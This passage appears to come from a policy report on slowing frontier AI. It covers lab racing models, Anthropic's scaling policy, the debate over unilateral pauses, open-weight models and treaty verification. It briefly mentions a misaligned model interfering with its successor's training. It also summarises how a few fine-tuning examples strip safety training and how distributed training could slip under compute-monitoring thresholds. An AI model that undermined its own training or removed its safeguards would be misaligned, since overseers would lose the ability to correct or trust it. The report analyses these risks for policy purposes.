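Even so, one company's restraint always lowers the risk in these cases. The companies are equally careful, so there is again no selection effect, but having less careful rivals would not be enough to reverse the result. The restrained company would still pose less danger, and total danger could rise only if its rivals sped up enough to offset that reduction. Gan counts danger from every company, as in the last column of the first example. Stopping could do more harm if the first company to finish protected everyone else.

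With three companies, if one slows down slightly, the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company is worth without it, and slow down if it is worth more. Gan's main case is exactly at that boundary, so the model gives no general reason to expect rivals to slow down too. Gan also inferred the strength of the competition, choosing κ so that companies would spend 50% on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, each month of delay must reduce the hazard by 1.7% to be worthwhile for a racing company, about seven times the reduction the common rule requires.

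A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each could gain by breaking it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan calculates that if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also raise capability research to 75% of compute, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

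### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards the company should have before it trains or releases more capable models. When Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023, it said it would pause training if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

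The second version, in October 2024, made a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the overall risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The third version, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This selection effect became the company's stated reason for not stopping. Anthropic still said it would delay dangerous development while it had a significant lead, but it did not promise to keep waiting if it lost that lead.

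How much this promise restrains the company depends on the size of its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use when it matters. CA23 also infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then pause for alignment research. Anthropic did postpone its next pretraining run in November without waiting for rivals to do the same, so it is willing to do more than the policy requires, at least for a couple of months.

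### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. But agreeing that everyone should slow down does not settle what one company should do if the others carry on.

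In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticizes the view that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and objects that people who hold it have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

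Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause, hopefully for decades. In Plan C, his fallback, the companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then pause together just before superintelligence. They would "burn the lead" by spending it on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI, and release the result just before a less careful rival caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if no worldwide pause happens in time.

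His argument depends on four premises: a worldwide pause is fairly unlikely, careful companies would build safer AI than their rivals, they would really stop when the time came, and stopping now would not make a worldwide pause much more likely. Outside evaluators can test whether careful companies build safer AI by comparing companies' models and safeguards, although today's models may reveal little about superintelligent ones. Whether those companies would really stop is much harder to test in advance, because a company's incentive to keep going will be strongest just when it is supposed to stop.

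The best time to pause is also uncertain. Alexander wants to save the lead for models on the brink of superintelligence, because researchers could learn more from them. In Gan's single-company model, though, an immediate pause was best unless much of what researchers learned from early models stopped applying to later ones. Researchers could test whether those lessons still apply by checking how well methods developed on older models work on newer ones.

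Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander on economic grounds. Companies reduce risk by paying for monitoring or by waiting when something looks dangerous, and they can afford this only if they are ahead and have some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. In the public-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's safety likewise rises with its lead. Records of safety spending could show whether real companies behave this way. Decker also thinks that for at least three years AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone, which, if true, is a reason to save a lead for later.

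In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that calls to stop generally ruin Plan C. He thinks extreme ones could, but reasonable ones would probably help both plans. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both, but that this doesn't mean every person or group must. He also argues that it is up to the builders to give a very good reason for continuing to make something that might kill everyone.

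Part of this disagreement is about how much influence one company has, and the three-company example shows how much is needed. Suppose only the first AI matters, a worldwide pause would lower the risk to 2%, and there would be no such pause if A carried on. If A stops for good and nobody follows, the risk rises from 10% to 20%. Stopping therefore reduces the expected risk only if it has more than about a 56% chance of leading to a worldwide pause. If A's own AI had an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, anything above about 11% would be enough. The case for stopping is therefore much stronger if the careful company is only slightly safer than the next one.

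Mowshowitz also thinks resignations obviously help when the people leaving raise the alarm. Researchers could test this by tracking opinion polls and the progress of legislation after prominent resignations, though other events in the same period, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would also affect both.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too much would do very little harm compared with stopping it too little, and that society would be unlikely to leave a valuable technology unused for very long. This is a good argument for a general stop, but a weaker one for a stop by one company, because the likely harm in that case is that someone less careful continues developing AI.

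In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test, he argues, because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and must therefore get ahead. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the race.

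No experiment can show whether people should follow that rule, but Buterin's worry that companies are poor judges of their own carefulness is a factual one, and the industry's history gives it some support. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety, but both companies also became competitors in the race.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that he too wants to bargain first, but that if bargaining fails, the better side should not simply surrender. For example, he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. Pace responds with an analogy in which a government learns that a drug cartel is planning a coup. A militia plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartel and then restore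 democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartel, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

The two analogies differ in how dangerous the better side is. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but a company that builds an AI it cannot control may itself cause the catastrophe. Pace's analogy fits better if the careful company's AI is nearly as dangerous as its rival's, and Alexander's if it is much safer.

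### Pausing on condition that others follow

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training. During the pause, its capability researchers work on alignment or products instead of losing their jobs.

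The company would define the pause itself, using its existing teams and projects. That is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the company could change its definition later to fit what others were willing to do.

This avoids most of the harm in the three-company example. If A pauses for two months and nobody follows, it still finishes first, so even a small chance of persuading B and C to pause too may be worth the delay. But A then has only one month of its lead left for later. If the leading company is less than a month ahead, as CA23 expects Anthropic to be, a two-month pause would let a rival overtake it.

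A conditional pause also requires a company to judge whether its rivals have followed. A rival might announce a pause but continue small experiments, or slow down for commercial reasons unrelated to the offer. Irving concedes that companies do not usually act on such ambiguous evidence, so a conditional pause may be no easier to get from them than a simple one. Placing outside evaluators in each company, the first step in Amodei's plan, could make the evidence clearer.

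Rivals might wait out the pause, since they know the company will resume if they do nothing. The company could lose staff or customers in the meantime, or find it hard to restart work it had just called too dangerous. Irving's proposal therefore assumes that at least one important rival would like to slow down and is held back mainly by fear of falling behind.

Companies could test that assumption without giving up much by pausing briefly, setting an end date and stating publicly what rivals would have to do for the pause to continue. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is only a rough test. If OpenAI or Google delayed a run before January, that would be some evidence for Irving's view. If neither did, that would be weaker evidence against it, because Anthropic also had internal reasons to wait.

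## Open-weight models taking up restricted work

If the leading companies slow down, other developers might carry on, and some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded a copy.

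### How the shift would happen

Critics of slowing down fear that it would make the best closed models scarcer, more expensive or more restricted, and that users would switch to models they can download. Investors and researchers would follow the users, and open-weight models would improve and spread faster than they otherwise would have. Some people would then remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

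Whether work shifts to open-weight models depends on the kind of slowdown. The AI Futures Project's emergency pause would give all of a company's compute to customers, so closed models would probably become cheaper and more plentiful for a while. A licensing rule that held back new models would do the opposite. Companies also restrict access on their own. OpenAI, for example, let only a limited group of testers use the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

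The middle of the chain mixes two shifts, one in which models people use and one in who develops new capabilities. If a company replaces a closed model with an existing open-weight one, no model becomes more capable. The switch may still add risk, because the closed model's developer can no longer monitor what the company does with it. Open-weight developers replace the frontier work that a slowdown stops only if they build new capabilities that the closed companies have stopped building.

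### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, used 17 tests, eight of them private. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking.

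| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General capability on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | The same, for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| LessWrong analysis | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
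| LessWrong analysis | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably in part because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's older index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with one that relies mostly on private questions or answers, and the gap grew to 12 points.

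Moonshot had not released Kimi's weights at that point. The best models already available to download scored 32 on the new index, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so training on public tests may explain only part of the difference.

Unreleased closed models make the true lag longer, as with the American lead over China, and catching up after a halt could take longer than the lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. An open-weight developer that matched OpenAI's pace over that period would need about as long to close the gap, and one moving at half that pace would need 17 months.

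Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up faster. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If these trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But developers who improve their models by copying the leaders will slow down as they get closer to them.

### What American companies' use of Chinese models shows

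Much of the best evidence on the shift in use comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. They found that American businesses, from startups to the largest corporations, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its developer's service costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

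Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thinks replacing one would take six months.

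These companies switched when no government was slowing American AI. Their choices show that many users will leave closed models over price alone, so a slowdown that made closed models more expensive would presumably lead more of them to leave. The report doesn't compare companies that lost access to a closed model with companies that kept it, so it can't show how many more would leave.

More users may not bring Chinese developers more revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash, which run the downloaded models themselves, both said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Their spending goes to whoever supplies the computers. According to the committees, the leading Chinese developers lose a lot of money on their models and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. More American users would not directly give these developers more to spend on research, although popularity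 might persuade the Chinese government to keep funding them.

Some new open-weight licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which could bring developers more income. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open-weight models depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue attracts further investment. Tracking how much licence income developers spend on training would be a better test than counting downloads of whether restricted work is moving to open-weight models.

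The committees want a national effort to build American open-weight models that companies can download, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These are among the 12 recommendations that Smalley (2026) counted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. An American open-weight programme would work against a slowdown unless the slowdown's limits also applied to it.

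### The evidence in "The Open-Weight Paradox"

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues more generally that restrictions displace risk. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that when governments restrict access to AI and offer no supervised alternative, people turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and illegal supplies, so regulators see less of how AI is used.

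His clearest evidence is chip smuggling. By December 2025, American authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The smuggling is a direct result of export controls, but it does not show that the controls failed overall. At about $31,000 a chip, $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips, and Chinese companies might have bought far more if the trade had been legal.

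The other evidence shows correlation at most. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run smaller models on ordinary computers. But closed models were also becoming cheaper and easier to get in most countries as open models spread, so restrictions are unlikely to have caused that spread.

Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. Such bans clearly don't stop everyone. But the figure reflects whether any employees were thought to be using the tools, not how much they used them, so it could be this high even if the bans stopped 90% of employees. Many popular public tools also run on closed models, so the survey is little evidence of a move to open-weight ones.

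The paper does not include a similar group that faced no restriction. OpenAI's limits on Astra make such a comparison possible. Researchers could check whether the use of open-weight models after September 2026 increased more among security specialists without full access than among people in other fields whom the limits did not affect.

Even if Gomes is right, his argument is mainly about restrictions on access to open-weight models. A slowdown of frontier training would leave existing models available, and people who can still use a recent closed model have less reason to look for an illegal substitute.

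### Removing safeguards and recalling models

The last part of the chain has much stronger support. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's service for customising models, so closed models have the same weakness wherever companies offer such a service, but a company can monitor that service or shut it down. The House committees estimate that anyone could remove the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

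Some open-weight models barely need their safeguards removed before they will attempt restricted work. According to TechInformed, American and British government testers found that the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to carry out attacks or build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the best closed models. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

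That weakness did not last long. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The House committees also cite public reports that a hacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks.

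Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. On the company's own hacking test, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material took away about a sixth of the improvement.

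The small effect suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The removal did little to limit what attackers can get, because they can use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. A user could also restore what Moonshot removed by training Kimi on hacking material.

Developers can test for this before they release a model. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its high-risk level for biology. Such a test can justify releasing a model well behind the frontier, but it would more often give developers a reason to withhold one close to the frontier.

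Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so an open-weight model adds a continuing risk that no later pause can end. A government that learned a closed model was dangerous could order the developer to switch it off, but if the model were open-weight, the government could only try to stop the next release and help people defend themselves against the copies already in circulation.

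### Whether compute rules can reach open-weight developers

Open-weight developers also need thousands of chips to train a leading model, so a government can regulate them much as it can regulate closed companies. Whether a rule covers them depends on where it sets the compute limit. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its much rougher estimates for closed models are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4.

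The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and all those open-weight models fall below that threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid them because its limit is 10^24 FLOP. A cap meant only for the largest closed companies could therefore let open-weight developers continue, and better algorithms would steadily increase how capable a model they could train under the cap.

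A bigger problem is that an American rule would cover Amazon Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, but not Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that is about three months behind. The United States can restrict Moonshot's supply of chips, though the White House accused the company in July of using banned ones. It would need China's help to limit what Moonshot does with the chips it already has.

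Compute rules also do little once a developer has released the weights, since using or altering a model takes far less compute than training it. The largest models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That is slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. But users can rent bigger machines, and smaller models need much less memory.

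Gomes proposes building the controls into chips. A tamper-resistant part of each chip would record large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. He admits that older chips would keep working for years without these controls. If the controls worked, they could also help enforce a slowdown on open-weight developers.

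### Training spread over many small sites

Developers might avoid rules on large data centres by linking many small ones. Ordinary training requires chips to exchange data constantly over fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes over the internet and continue from the combined version.

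The American startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2026, the Templar project trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute is about nine times higher for DeepSeek-V3.2 and more than 100 times higher for GPT-5.

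Training across scattered sites has therefore not reached a scale that could replace frontier work, though it is large enough to matter for enforcement. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, both runs would have needed inspectors' approval. But each site that trained INTELLECT-1 had only eight H100s, half the number at which the treaty would require monitoring.

If a site with 16 H100s can do about 10^22 FLOP in a week, as MIRI's figures imply, 32 sites could match DeepSeek-V3.2's training compute in three months, with chips worth about $16 million. Matching GPT-5 would take about 500 sites, and Grok 4 about 3,800. These are minimums, because slow connections between sites waste computing time. Sixteen H100s also have too little memory to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the sites would have to split up the model and exchange far more data. A secret network of 32 sites is more plausible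 than one of 3,800, which would need so many chips and people that someone would probably notice.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate and grade a model's attempts separately. The first large-scale use of secret networks may therefore be to improve models people have already downloaded.

### If closed models stop improving

Many open-weight developers learn from closed models. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. An essay on Interconnects says open-weight models are perpetually catching up because closed companies keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If closed companies stopped, use could therefore shift to open-weight models immediately and on a large scale, while development would shift less and more slowly.

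How much a frontier slowdown would slow open-weight developers depends on what they can do without copying frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at difficult hacking. Copying may pass on common skills more easily than rare ones. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 28% on a new private coding test, slightly above the closed Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%. DeepSeek is probably doing more than copying if its model can beat a closed one on questions it has not seen, though this is only one test.

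Developers may also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3. According to the House committees, the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October, China also proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

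A slowdown could strengthen the trend away from open weights by letting companies that are behind catch up. Giving a model away helps such a company win users, but once it matches the best closed models, it can charge for access instead. However, Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

### The case for openness

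Defenders of open-weight models think restricting them would also do harm. Mozilla gives examples of people whom the large companies serve badly. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These uses do not need frontier capabilities, so a slowdown that applied only to the largest models would not affect them.

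Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without its developer's permission. Ivanov's study of limits on pretraining loss, for example, relied on open-weight models. During a pause, such models would let many more people take part in safety research. Outside scrutiny has limits, though, since Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases fully disclosed how the developers had assembled the training data.

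Security is the most disputed benefit. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that attackers tend to avoid closed models because developers monitor them, so restricting those models mostly hurts defenders. He wants companies to make strong closed models widely available, with monitoring, and American companies to release more open-weight models. He noted in July that years of widely available AI had not transformed hacking.

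That was less reassuring by October, when a wave of serious software flaws came to light. Lambert (2026) then wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, and took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that defenders were responding. The wave does not show that attackers relied on open-weight models, since closed models can find flaws too. But the Firefox result exposes a weakness in Saxe's argument. When defenders publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw, and attackers can use a cheap open-weight model to exploit it before users install the update.

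Defenders currently have a head start of about six or seven months, during which only closed models have the newest hacking abilities. If closed companies paused and open-weight developers slowed somewhat, defenders would have longer to fix the flaws that today's best models can find. But if open-weight developers then built stronger models, attackers would get each new ability at the same time as defenders.

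## Development driven into secrecy

A slowdown can make developers more secretive, so that outsiders learn less about the most capable AI. Companies may keep their strongest models to themselves, governments may move AI development into classified projects, and a country that has signed an agreement to slow down may secretly break it.

### Models that companies do not release

A rule that requires approval only before release gives a company a reason to delay releasing a model. The company can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one, while outsiders do not know what the model can do.

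A slowdown adds most to the secrecy around unreleased models when it delays releases without slowing development. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every four months and releases each one two months later. Its staff then have a better model than the public about half the time. If an approval process lengthens the delay to ten months, staff are always two or three models ahead of the public. If the rules also slow training, so that each new model takes eight months, staff are only one or two ahead.

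Outside users and researchers often find faults that a developer missed, but they cannot find faults in a model they have never seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers arise before release, such as a misaligned model interfering with its successor's training. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during development, so testing the finished model would have been too late to catch it.

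Companies already keep a good deal secret, and a slowdown would widen the gap between what they know and what the public knows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside testers also work under restrictions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

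A well-designed rule could narrow it instead. The AI Futures Project would apply its emergency pause to internal models too, and its older-models rule would normally let the public use new models first.

If the law required a pause after every serious incident, a company would have much more to lose by reporting an incident. A regulator could counter this by punishing concealment far more heavily than the incident itself.

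### Classified government projects

A government that restricts companies may exempt its own laboratories, or take over the companies' work because it fears a rival. A classified project might protect its models better than today's companies do, but secrecy alone would not keep out spies, and it might hide the work from the public more reliably than from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing suppliers could have Chinese means of surveillance or sabotage inside its data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

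Independent researchers could not test the project's models, and employees who described a danger in public could go to prison. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes substitutes for these outside checks. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Staff would have protected ways to object, and technical employees as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. These measures would help, but people outside the project would still have to trust insiders they could not question.

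Rivals would also know less about who was ahead, which is not always bad. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams took fewer risks when each knew only its own capability than when everything was public. But real governments often assume the worst about what they can't see. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build more. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few of them.

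How much a slowdown would add to this kind of secrecy depends largely on whether it exempts national security work. If it does, classified laboratories become the only legal place to build stronger models. Nobody gains by moving work into government laboratories if the limits cover them too.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the best-known example of a country secretly breaking a ban on a dangerous technology. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Members promised never to develop, make or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they had or convert them to peaceful use.

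The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the government soon set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

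In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Independent scientists reached Sverdlovsk that year and found that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

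The programme stayed hidden for so long partly because the treaty provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were little help, because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that grows germs for weapons. The people who knew about the programme worked under military secrecy in a closed society.

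The Soviet case shows that a ban without inspections can fail completely, but it is weaker evidence that such a ban increases risk. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972 and might well have continued without a treaty. The United States had given up its own in 1969, so it did not disarm because of the treaty. The added harm was that other countries, believing the weapons were gone, had less reason to prepare defences against them.

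Inspections worked much better for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 medium-range missiles in under four years, with inspectors from the other country watching. Each country also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

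A large data centre is about as easy to see as a missile factory, but nobody can reliably tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that rules without verification encourage people to evade them secretly, as happened with biological weapons.

Even a treaty with inspections can fail if requesting them is politically awkward. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. AMC Insights (2026) notes that countries have not used such rights against violators with a powerful protector. It proposes an AI monitoring network that draws on data about electricity grids and chip exports. Unusual patterns would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation.

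### Why there is less time to respond as a pause goes on

Inspectors have to find cheating while the other side can still respond, and the time available for this is called the response window. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this window shrinks in a scenario where two countries agree to a 36-month pause, with the leader six months ahead. Both countries keep adding compute, as in Gan's other scenarios.

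If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it starts later, it has more compute and needs less time: 8.6 months from month 12, and 5.7 from month 24. By then the leader has lost more than half of its time to react, even though the gap between the two countries' declared models has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would find one started on the first day before it reached the leader's level, but would be too late for one started a year into the pause.

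Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to stay in the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, the other resumes development and both get 1.0, the payoff from racing.

Let w be the response window in months and m the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme. They miss it for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement is at least as attractive as cheating if

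2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which works out as mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. A fairly small chance is enough because a country that gets caught loses more than it would gain by succeeding.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept a monitoring level m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that level, deterring cheating requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

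| What changes | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main example) | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
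| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 | Never starts |

Shared safety research makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring is half the price, the agreement does not break down in month 31.8. By then the planned restart is too close for a secret programme to catch up before it.

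The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of these dates, because Gan made up the payoffs and costs. The dates are also based on a lower risk than the rest of Gan's scenario, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, cooperation is only slightly better than racing, so the agreement ends almost immediately unless monitoring gets cheaper.

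Deterring a rational government is easier than preventing cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, this would cost each country 5.2, while cooperation is worth only 1.5. The two countries would pay for it only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what Gan assumes.

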